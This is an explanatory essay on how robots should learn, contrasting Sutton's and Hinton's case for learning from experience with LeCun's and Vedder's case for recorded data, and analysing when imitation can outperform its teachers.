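For example, under ordinary friction a cup slides a distance proportional to the square of its starting speed. In suitable units, $d=v^2$. Suppose the robot's model can represent only a straight line. The best line for all speeds from 0 to 4 is about $d=4v-2.7$, with a typical error of 1.2. If today's job needs only speeds from 1 to 2, the line $d=3v-2.2$ has a typical error of just 0.07. But if tomorrow's job needs a speed of 3.5, that line predicts 8.3 when the cup will slide 12.3, so the robot has to learn again.

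A bigger network could store the curve, but Sutton and Javed would answer that there is always something else it can't store, if only because the world contains other agents. Two equally complex systems cannot each hold a complete model of the other. That seems right, but the hypothesis doesn't determine how large the remaining errors are or whether they matter. A robot can, for example, put a cup on a shelf without modelling the owner's mind.

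Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because of this hypothesis. Any simulator is a small world that leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving companies that train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers keep finding and fixing errors in the simulator. He would rather have the agent learn and correct its own simulator. Amigo and colleagues' humanoid partly achieved this, since its world model was learned from recordings, but people ran the seven rounds of correction.

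All of this supports learning throughout an agent's life, but it doesn't show that the agent should avoid human data at the beginning. Javed accepts any amount of pre-training and objects only if the agent stops learning afterwards.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

An agent that keeps learning has to avoid forgetting what it already knows. University of Alberta lecture slides define catastrophic forgetting as performing poorly on past tasks after learning new ones. It happens because different skills use the same weights.

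Suppose a robot adds two weights to predict how many centimetres a standard push will move an object. The weight $w_1$ applies to every object, and $w_2$ applies only to tins. Practice with mugs has set $w_1$ to 10 and left $w_2$ at 0, so the robot correctly predicts 10 cm for a mug. It then practises only with tins, which slide 2 cm. Its initial prediction for tins is also 10 cm, which is 8 cm too high, and gradient descent with equal step sizes corrects this by subtracting 4 from each weight. The robot now correctly predicts $6-4=2$ cm for a tin, but it predicts 6 cm for a mug, even though mugs still slide 10 cm.

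One old remedy is to keep rehearsing stored examples, which Hinton and a colleague tried in 1987. Sutton prefers to give each weight its own step size. If $w_1$ had a step size of 0.01 and $w_2$ one of 0.5, practice with tins would lower $w_1$ only to 9.84, and the robot would still know about mugs. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out the algorithm that Sutton published in 1992 for learning these step sizes:

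$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i \qquad \alpha_i=e^{\beta_i} \qquad \beta_i\leftarrow\beta_i+\theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $x_i$ the input to weight $i$, $\theta$ a small constant, and $h_i$ a fading record of the weight's recent changes. $\alpha_i$ grows when a new error pushes the weight in the same direction as those changes, because the earlier steps were too small, and shrinks when the error pushes it back. When the robot switches between mugs and tins, mugs push $w_1$ up and tins push it down, so $\alpha_1$ shrinks and $w_1$ changes slowly, while $w_2$ adapts quickly.

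The robot can learn which weight to protect only after it has gone back and forth between mugs and tins. This may be why Javed thinks the method won't work if it is added to an existing language model, and that the model would have to learn with it from scratch. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the 1992 algorithm is for simple weighted sums like this one, and large networks are much harder.

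Networks that train for a long time can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's explanation is that a network's random initial weights give it a variety of units to build on, and training gradually uses up this variety. For example, a unit that has come to output zero for every input receives no gradient and stays useless. Continual backpropagation trains the network in the ordinary way but also keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. If a new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, it doesn't initially affect the network's output, and training then determines whether it becomes useful.

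Sutton's group published continual backpropagation in *Nature* in 2024. In their experiments, ordinary networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network, while networks using the method kept learning. The method doesn't by itself preserve old skills, so Sutton wants to combine it with separate step sizes.

### How much practice people need

Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, raised a problem for both imitation and experience when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He said current models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might have prepared people for driving, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People learn those quickly too, so Sutskever suspects that they have a better way of learning. He also predicted that another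 hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what models can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

Patel's case for imitation as a starting point is strong in robotics, because a robot that begins with random actions may wait a long time for its first reward. If each attempt takes 30 seconds and random pushes succeed once in 10,000 tries, the wait would average about 83 hours. With a policy cloned from people that succeeds once in ten tries, it would average five minutes.

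Sutton rejected the idea that imitation gives language models prior knowledge. He said a first guess has to be about something that experience can check, and there is no right thing to say. But there is a right thing to do when a robot has to put a cup on a mark, so by his own standard a policy cloned from human demonstrations can count as prior knowledge. His other argument is historical and comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He says that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" because researchers become attached to it and are overtaken by methods that scale with computing power. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which used no human games. But AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly, and a physical robot can't speed up its attempts in the same way.

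Sutton does agree with Sutskever about the problem. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that researchers adjust their systems by hand until they generalise. This is hard to reconcile with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which held that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Sutton was calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they needed fundamentally new ideas.

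### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton founded the new lab, Oak Lab, with Javed. Its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Javed concedes that this is impossible today because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He hopes that better hardware and algorithms will make it possible in five to ten years.

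*The Oak Architecture*, presented at NeurIPS, outlines Sutton's design. Every part learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and the agent invents its own abstractions. A robot might construct a feature such as "the cup is touching the wall", set itself the task of bringing that about, learn how, learn a model of what follows, and plan with that model. The features come from the agent's experience rather than human labels, so its concepts would go beyond imitation. Silver's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari, so Sutton's claim that nobody in the field yet does this is too broad. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody does it with abstractions the agent discovered itself, is more accurate.

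Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much larger. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner", which is meant to discover everything from motor skills to science for itself, without pre-training or imitation. They are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in both companies, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence.

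They also write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, Silver is relying on something that Sutton and Javed think is far too small. A simulation would solve the problem of slow practice, and the agent might find better strategies in it, or concepts that people lack. But the agent could discover only what the simulation contains, so it couldn't learn, for example, how much a real mug weighs.

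Neither company has yet reported results from a complete agent. Oak Lab has described early tests comparing ordinary gradient descent with NetworkIDBD, a version of the 1992 step-size algorithm for networks. The tests cover the learning rule but not what an agent can discover with it.

### Further than Hinton

Sutton counts a belief as knowledge only if it predicts something in the agent's own stream of experience, whereas Hinton hopes that language models can improve by making their beliefs consistent. Sutton still admires language models as a scientific breakthrough, and estimates that skilful use of language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

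Sutton is also more cautious than Hinton about pooling what many copies of an agent have learned. He agrees that copying a trained agent would save every new one from starting over. But he told Patel that an agent that absorbs what a distant copy has learned might take in something that changes or destroys it, as a computer can with a virus. The big world hypothesis gives another reason not to average what separately trained robots have learned, since different kitchens need different approximations.

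Hinton and Sutton disagree most sharply about a robot that begins with human data and then practises for years. Hinton's view implies that the early copying should help, or at least do no harm. Sutton accepts that in principle it need not do harm, but he expects systems that learn from experience alone to do better eventually.

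## The case for learning mostly from recorded data

Hinton and Sutton both expect an agent's own experience to matter more eventually than anything people recorded for it. Other researchers expect most of a robot's world model to come from data the robot did not generate, and the rest from its own practice. They disagree about which recordings matter: Yann LeCun wants machines to watch video of the world before they act in it, while the roboticist Kyle Vedder wants robots to begin by imitating people on a large scale, as language models did. Another argument, from anthropology, is that people learned most of what they know by copying others.

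### Watching before acting

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agrees with Sutton that language models are the wrong foundation. He considers them a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In 2025 he quit as Meta's chief AI scientist to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

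In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes working for at least ten years on networks that predict video. He hoped such a network would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. To his surprise, prediction succeeded first with text. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame.

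Suppose a cup is about to topple and is equally likely to fall left or right, so that a certain pixel is equally likely to be white (1) or black (0). A network trained to minimise the squared error of a single prediction will predict 0.5, because its average squared error is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if it predicts either white or black. The resulting image shows two half-transparent cups. Modern video generators avoid this blur by producing one sharp possible future, but they still have to generate every visible detail, including each leaf on a tree outside the window.

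LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns video into a representation, and a predictor $P$ uses the representation of the visible part, $x$, to predict the representation of a hidden or future part, $y$:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert P(E(x))-E(y)\rVert_1$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Since the formula doesn't include pixels, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out what the predictor can't predict, such as the leaves, and keeping what it can, such as the path of a sliding cup. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without using the position of every molecule.

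The encoder could also bring the loss to zero by producing the same numbers for every scene. To prevent this collapse, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes the target $E(y)$ from a second copy of the encoder, which receives no gradient and whose weights slowly track those of the first.

LeCun worked on V-JEPA 2 while he was at Meta. The team trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, which would take a person about 170 years of waking life to watch. The videos don't record any motor commands. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered remotely. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next image from the current image and the movement of the robot's hand. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards.

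To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a representation $z_g$. From the present representation $z$ and the hand's position $s$, the robot looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to the goal:

$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\lVert P(a_{1:T};s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

The planner samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the chosen movement, looks again and replans. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. Cosmos, a video generator used in the same way, took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

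The team tested the model in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by behavioural cloning, first on over a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
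| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better with far less robot data, which suggests that predicting what happens in the world can make better use of recordings than copying what people did. It also had help from the team, which gave the robot two intermediate pictures as well as the final one for picking and placing, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

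Hinton's limit on imitation doesn't apply directly to a system like this. It is trained to predict where the hand and the cup go, not which action the person chose, so the planner can pick a push that nobody demonstrated. But the recordings still restrict it. The team limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the data and the model's predictions about them were less reliable.

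Later work has removed some of the help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors at Meta with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2. Some of those recordings come from robots that practised grasping by trial and error, so recorded data isn't always human data. Given only a picture of the final goal, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. A leading imitation policy, π0.5, scored 5%, 0% and 53%, but the comparison is rough because it followed written instructions instead of pictures.

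Zholus and colleagues also measured how the prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$, and fitted the curve

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

Here $E$ is a floor that extra compute cannot remove. The largest models were already close to it with their original training method and data. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered the floor, so it doesn't depend only on the recordings. In simulated kitchens, the models needed about $10^{20}$ operations of training to move the hand to a position and about $10^{22}$ to push an object toward a target. They learned how the robot's own arm moves with far less training than they needed to learn how it affects other things.

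AMI Labs' own results are so far mostly from simulation. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it intermediate goals. With three levels, a simulated four-legged robot's success in a maze rose from 18% to 73%. The higher levels kept information about the robot's position but not its legs, as expected from LeCun's argument about abstraction. In simulated tasks with blocks and cubes, however, the higher levels discarded little information. On recordings of real robots, the team compared the model's plans with what had happened, but did not use the model to control a robot.

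*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), by one of the H-JEPA researchers, brings back imitation. Its network learns to predict the next representation and to reproduce recorded actions, and its planner chooses among actions that the imitating part proposes. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Searching among proposals that resemble human actions is much faster, but presumably less likely to find an action that no person would try.

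Sutton would object that a model trained this way stops learning once it is in use. V-JEPA 2 failed to grasp the box in 15 of 20 trials, and none of those failures changed its weights.

Another objection is that a model that learns by watching may discard information it needs. How far a mug slides can look random on video because video doesn't record how hard someone pushed it, and a JEPA learns to leave out what looks random. AMI's researchers seem to have run into a version of this problem. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes a further paper on why plain next-step prediction fails for controlling robots. The remedy is to train the network to also infer which action came between two successive representations, so that it has to keep whatever actions change. Zhang and colleagues used the same remedy on their real-robot recordings, and video alone was not enough because the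 remedy requires recorded actions.

LeCun wants machines to learn by experiment as well as by watching. He says that a system should try actions whose outcomes it is unsure of, as eight-month-old infants do when they throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. V-JEPA 2's planner doesn't experiment in this way, since it picks the actions that it predicts will reach the goal. LeCun's disagreement with Sutton is therefore about how much an agent should learn before it starts experimenting.

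### Following the course of language models

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will follow the course of language models. From 2019 to 2023, laboratories trained larger and larger networks to imitate text from the web. They then chose the text more carefully and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have added reinforcement learning, which Vedder says now uses most of the computing power for training.

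He gives two reasons why imitation was not enough for language. When a network lacks the answer, a confident guess gets a lower loss than "I don't know", because the guess looks more like the correct text. Imitation also leads to causal confusion. In human conversations, earlier statements are usually good evidence for later ones, so a network that copies conversations learns to treat earlier statements as reliable, including its own mistakes.

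The same confusion can affect a robot. In recordings of people pushing cups, a hand that was motionless a moment ago is usually motionless now. A network trained on these recordings may learn to keep the robot motionless whenever it has just been motionless, so a robot that pauses by accident may never start again. Reinforcement learning corrects such habits because it scores the whole attempt, and the attempt scores zero if the cup never reaches the mark.

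Vedder thinks robotics is still between imitating everything available and choosing good examples to imitate. He points to GPT-6 Astra, which learned from first-person video of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots, and which can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Robotics lacks data. Zholus and colleagues assembled 6,692 hours, an amount that Hinton's imagined fleet of 10,000 robots would record in 40 minutes. Companies have turned to substitutes such as first-person video of people at work. They also use DAgger, in which a person supplies the right action wherever the robot's policy goes wrong, and these corrections are added to the training data. Vedder considers it untenable for people to do this for every new task.

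The research problem that remains, in his view, is how to make reinforcement learning work for robots. Language models have an advantage here because their situation is a file that a computer can copy. A common method lets a model attempt the same problem $N$ times and gives attempt $i$ credit according to how its reward compares with the average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 0.75 and each failure −0.25. With a physical robot, nobody can put the cup back in exactly the same place eight times, so an attempt might succeed only because the cup started somewhere easier. A simulator can restore the scene exactly and run thousands of attempts at once.

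Vedder is therefore confident in what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which a team measures a real scene, rebuilds it in a conventional physics simulator, trains the robot there, and returns the robot to the real scene. Companies are already investing in this approach. In July 2026 World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, took over a company that turns physical tasks into simulations for training robots (World Labs, *Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026).

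What a robot learns in simulation may not work outside it. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result to a real robot without changes, but that this works less well for many other tasks. Handling objects is probably harder because it depends on small details of contact. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, describes a gripper controlled by a policy trained in simulation. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the gripper lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% of trials ended in a safety stop. A softer gripper with the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and 16.7% ended in a safety stop.

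Measuring the real scene first should reduce such errors. But a camera that can measure a mug's shape can't measure its weight or how slippery its base is, so someone or something has to push the mug before the simulator can model it accurately.

### What people owe to copying

The seal-hunting example that Patel put to Sutton comes from Henrich, who argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to culture, the knowledge each generation copies from the last. Another of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough cyanide to cause illness after years of eating the root.

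Someone who learned only from experience would probably drop the extra steps, since nothing bad would happen at first. If the illness takes ten years to appear, a person could run only about five experiments in a lifetime. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for preparing it, people there had to find safe methods themselves, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in some regions. An agent that declined human data would discard the results of many such long experiments, which it could otherwise learn by reading.

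Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defended copying on different grounds when he replied to Sutton's interview in October 2025. He accepted much of the criticism, including that people shape every stage of a language model's training, but he did not accept animals as proof that learning can start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within tens of minutes because evolution has already set up much of its brain. It could not do this if it began with random muscle movements, as a reinforcement learner does. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pre-train a model on internet text, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution" because it gives reinforcement learning a starting point. He thinks the resulting models are less like animals than like ghosts, imperfect copies of the people who wrote the text.

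Patel defends imitation similarly on the Dwarkesh Podcast, comparing human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He also calls imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long, though the model is then rewarded only for matching what the writer wrote.

Sutton could reply to Karpathy that evolution tested every zebra against the world, whereas nobody has tested most of what the internet contains. Evolution also can't have stored much detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Spread over the brain's 100 trillion connections, that is 0.00006 bits per connection. Evolution must therefore have supplied mainly rough wiring and good ways of learning, whereas pre-training sets every weight in a network.

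Somebody had to discover each step Henrich describes before anyone could copy it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that, because of this, copying can spread without making a population better off. Suppose a behaviour suited to present conditions brings a benefit of 10, and working it out for oneself uses up 2, so people who experiment end up with 8. People who copy avoid that loss, but get the 10 only if what they copy still works. If it works 90% of the time, they average 9, and copying spreads. As fewer people experiment, more of the copied behaviour becomes outdated, until it works only 80% of the time. Copiers then average 8 too, the same as everyone would get if nobody copied.

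In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues analysed a strategy that escapes this result, which is to copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour fails. When copied behaviour works 80% of the time, such a person pays the cost of 2 in only a fifth of cases, and averages

$$10-0.2\times 2=9.6$$

This argument favours starting a robot on human data and then letting it practise. It also assumes that the copier notices failures, which is hard when they take ten years to appear. Someone can prepare manioc safely without knowing about cyanide, so copying can pass on a successful behaviour without the world model that explains it. A robot that copied the whole procedure could not tell which steps it could skip for a harmless variety of manioc.

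Hinton, Sutton, Silver and the advocates of recorded data disagree on four questions. The first is whether a system trained to imitate people can outperform them. If it often can, robots will need much less practice than Hinton and Sutton expect. The second is whether acting supplies facts that watching cannot. If it does, even the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2, or the recorded play from which the agent Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft, will leave gaps that a robot can fill only through its own practice. The third is whether language models mimic people without modelling the world, as Sutton claims. That depends on what trained networks represent, which researchers can examine in networks such as Othello-GPT, trained only on the moves of a board game. The fourth is whether an agent needs a body, or can learn as much beyond human data by running code and proving theorems.

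## When a learner that copies can outdo its teachers

In the experiment with badly labelled digits that Hinton described in the interview with Sana, a network made far fewer errors than its teacher. Still, Hinton and others think a system that copies people can't become much better than they are. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes a performance "ceiling" that depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Whether a robot could make far fewer errors than its teachers depends on the kind of mistakes they make and on the length of its task.

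### Half the labels wrong

Guan, Gulshan, Hinton and colleagues (2017) reported a version of the experiment in *Who Said What*. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed each training label with probability 0.5 to one of the other nine digits. They did this once, before training, so the network never saw the same image with two different labels. A small network trained on 50,000 of these images misread 2.29% of new ones, compared with 1.01% when every training label was right. With 80% of the training labels wrong, it misread 8.23%.

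About 5,000 of the training images are sevens. Roughly half keep the label "seven", and the rest are spread over the nine wrong digits, so each wrong label appears on about 278 images, or 5.6% of the sevens. As with the demonstrator who pushed a cup left 70% of the time, the network learns these proportions. It beats its teacher only because the researchers count its most probable answer, "seven".

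If there are ten possible labels and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, then with 80% of the labels wrong, the right label still appears 20% of the time and each wrong one 8.9%. At 90%, all ten are equally common, so a learner can't tell from the labels which one is right.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to read digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, and each wrong digit got about 10. Their best network still read 91% of new images correctly. Noisier labels required much more data, however. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 22,000 images to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 510,000.

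Now suppose the teacher labels every seven as a one and gets all the other digits right. Only about 10% of the labels are wrong, but the network learns to call every seven a one, and more data of the same kind won't help. A network can even do worse than its teacher. If the teacher labels a random 60% of the sevens as ones, about 6% of all labels are wrong, but a network that picks the most common label will call every seven a one and misread about 10% of the images.

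The learner's accuracy therefore depends mainly on whether the right answer is the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by biasing the wrong labels toward particular digits. The bias did little harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

Real teachers make both random and shared mistakes. Guan and colleagues trained a network on the opinions of 31 doctors who had graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The network learned to predict each doctor's opinion separately, then learned how much weight to give each one. It made fewer errors than a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. However, the grades used as correct answers came from three specialists who discussed each image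 until they agreed. If the network had graded an image correctly and the specialists had not, the test would have counted the network's grade as an error.

### A vote among chess players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model that outperforms every person whose data it copied. They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. They gave the networks no board, rules or player ratings. One network learned only from the games of players rated up to 1000, another from those of players up to 1300 and a third from those of players up to 1500.

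Such a network gives a probability $p(a)$ to each possible move $a$. An engineer can then sharpen these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a good move has a probability of 40% and three blunders have 20% each. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the good move's probability rises to 57%, and at 0.1 to 99.7%.

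Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one. A network that copies all three gives the good move a probability of two thirds in every position. At a temperature of 1, it does no better than any of the players, who each get two of the three positions right. At a very low temperature, it plays the good move every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that when all the teachers contribute equally in every situation, copying at a temperature of 1 never beats the best teacher, because the copy's expected reward is the average of theirs.

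At a temperature of 0.001, the networks that had copied players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000. The gain came from a few important positions. In the network that copied players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote removes occasional blunders.

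The network that copied players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. As they predicted, the moves in common positions were less varied in this network's training data than in the other two networks' data. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only three datasets. A network of 50 million parameters that isn't given the board position may also be unable to get far past 1500, whichever players it copies.

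In either case, voting removed errors but produced only moves that the players could have found. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of novel solutions.

Robots can benefit from the same effect, although many output a number, such as the speed of the hand, instead of choosing from a list. Suppose the best speed for pushing a cup is 10 cm per second, and 100 demonstrators each miss it by about 1 cm per second, some too fast and some too slow. Training on squared distance teaches the network their average, which is typically off by only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ cm per second. But if caution makes all of them push 2 cm per second too slowly, the robot will be too slow by the same amount. And if half of them go left around an obstacle and half go right, their average path leads straight into it.

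### Teachers who know different things

Voting fails when most teachers share a misconception, but a model may still learn from the minority who know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. The paper first reproduced the voting effect, which it calls skill denoising. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, a model that copied their writing got over 80% of the facts right. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

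In what they call skill selection, each expert knows a particular area and writes more about it than about other things. For example, suppose that nine of ten people believe a certain kind of mug is stable, and the tenth, a potter, knows that it tips over easily. If each of them writes one sentence about the mug, the false belief wins by nine to one. If the potter writes 20 sentences and the others one each, the truth wins by 20 to nine. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model that copies both can beat both only if

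$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that comes from $a$. Experts who know more about a question must also tend to contribute more of the data on it. When this tendency was strong and there were enough experts, the model answered almost everything correctly, even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

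A model can also combine facts when no single expert knows them all, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, a model trained on text from both could give the author's birthplace. Combining facts this way proved much harder. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, but it got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

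Language models benefit from learning from the internet's many authors, who write mostly about what they know. A robot's demonstrations may come from a few operators who learned the same procedure from the same instructor. These operators would probably share habits that a majority vote among them could not remove. It is therefore worth seeking varied demonstrators, even if some are less skilled.

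### How small mistakes add up

Reading a digit takes one decision, but a robot makes many during a task, and its small errors can accumulate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states precisely the standard result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator encounters, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then the policy's total penalty over $H$ steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $H^2\epsilon$.

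For example, suppose a robot makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps as long as it stays in familiar situations, and that after the first mistake every later step is also a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]\approx\frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the exact sum is 4.9 mistakes in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the robot would make only 0.1 and 0.2.

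More demonstrations may not help, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into trouble. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to copy a person's steering in a racing game, and it kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike. In Super Mario Bros., their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in.

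Their remedy was DAgger, the correction method that robotics companies now use. It collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes during training. The cloned policy acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the policy reached. The team then retrains the policy on all the data so far and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, the policy no longer fell off the track in the racing game.

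Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger can reduce the extra cost to about $uH\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the learner's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could correct a badly placed hand at a cost of 2, the bound with $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$ steps is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If the wrong action knocks the cup off the table, the expert can't recover either, and DAgger has no such advantage.

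DAgger keeps the learner from falling far below its expert, but it doesn't give it a better example to follow.

### Why longer tasks need not be worse

The calculation above assumes that $\epsilon$ stays the same as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues showed why this can be too pessimistic. If one network controls every step, a 200-step recording gives it twice as many examples as a 100-step one. With the same number of recordings, $\epsilon$ might then fall from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the expected number of mistakes would rise from 4.9 to 9.7, instead of to 18.8 if $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.001.

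Their proof bounds the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the whole attempt, instead of at single steps. With $n$ recordings, the logarithmic loss and a consistent demonstrator, this probability falls in proportion to $1/n$, whatever the length of the task. If the only reward is for getting the cup to the mark, the expected shortfall doesn't grow with the number of steps. Foster and colleagues also proved that under these assumptions no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, does better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

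These assumptions often fail for robots. The theory assumes that the network can reproduce the demonstrator's behavior, but a person steering a robot may see things that the robot's camera doesn't. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks of 50 to 450 steps, in which cloned policies fell much further short of the expert on longer tasks, while the gap grew less for policies trained with DAgger. The paper suggests that this was due more to the learner's inability to represent the expert's behavior than to a shortage of recordings.

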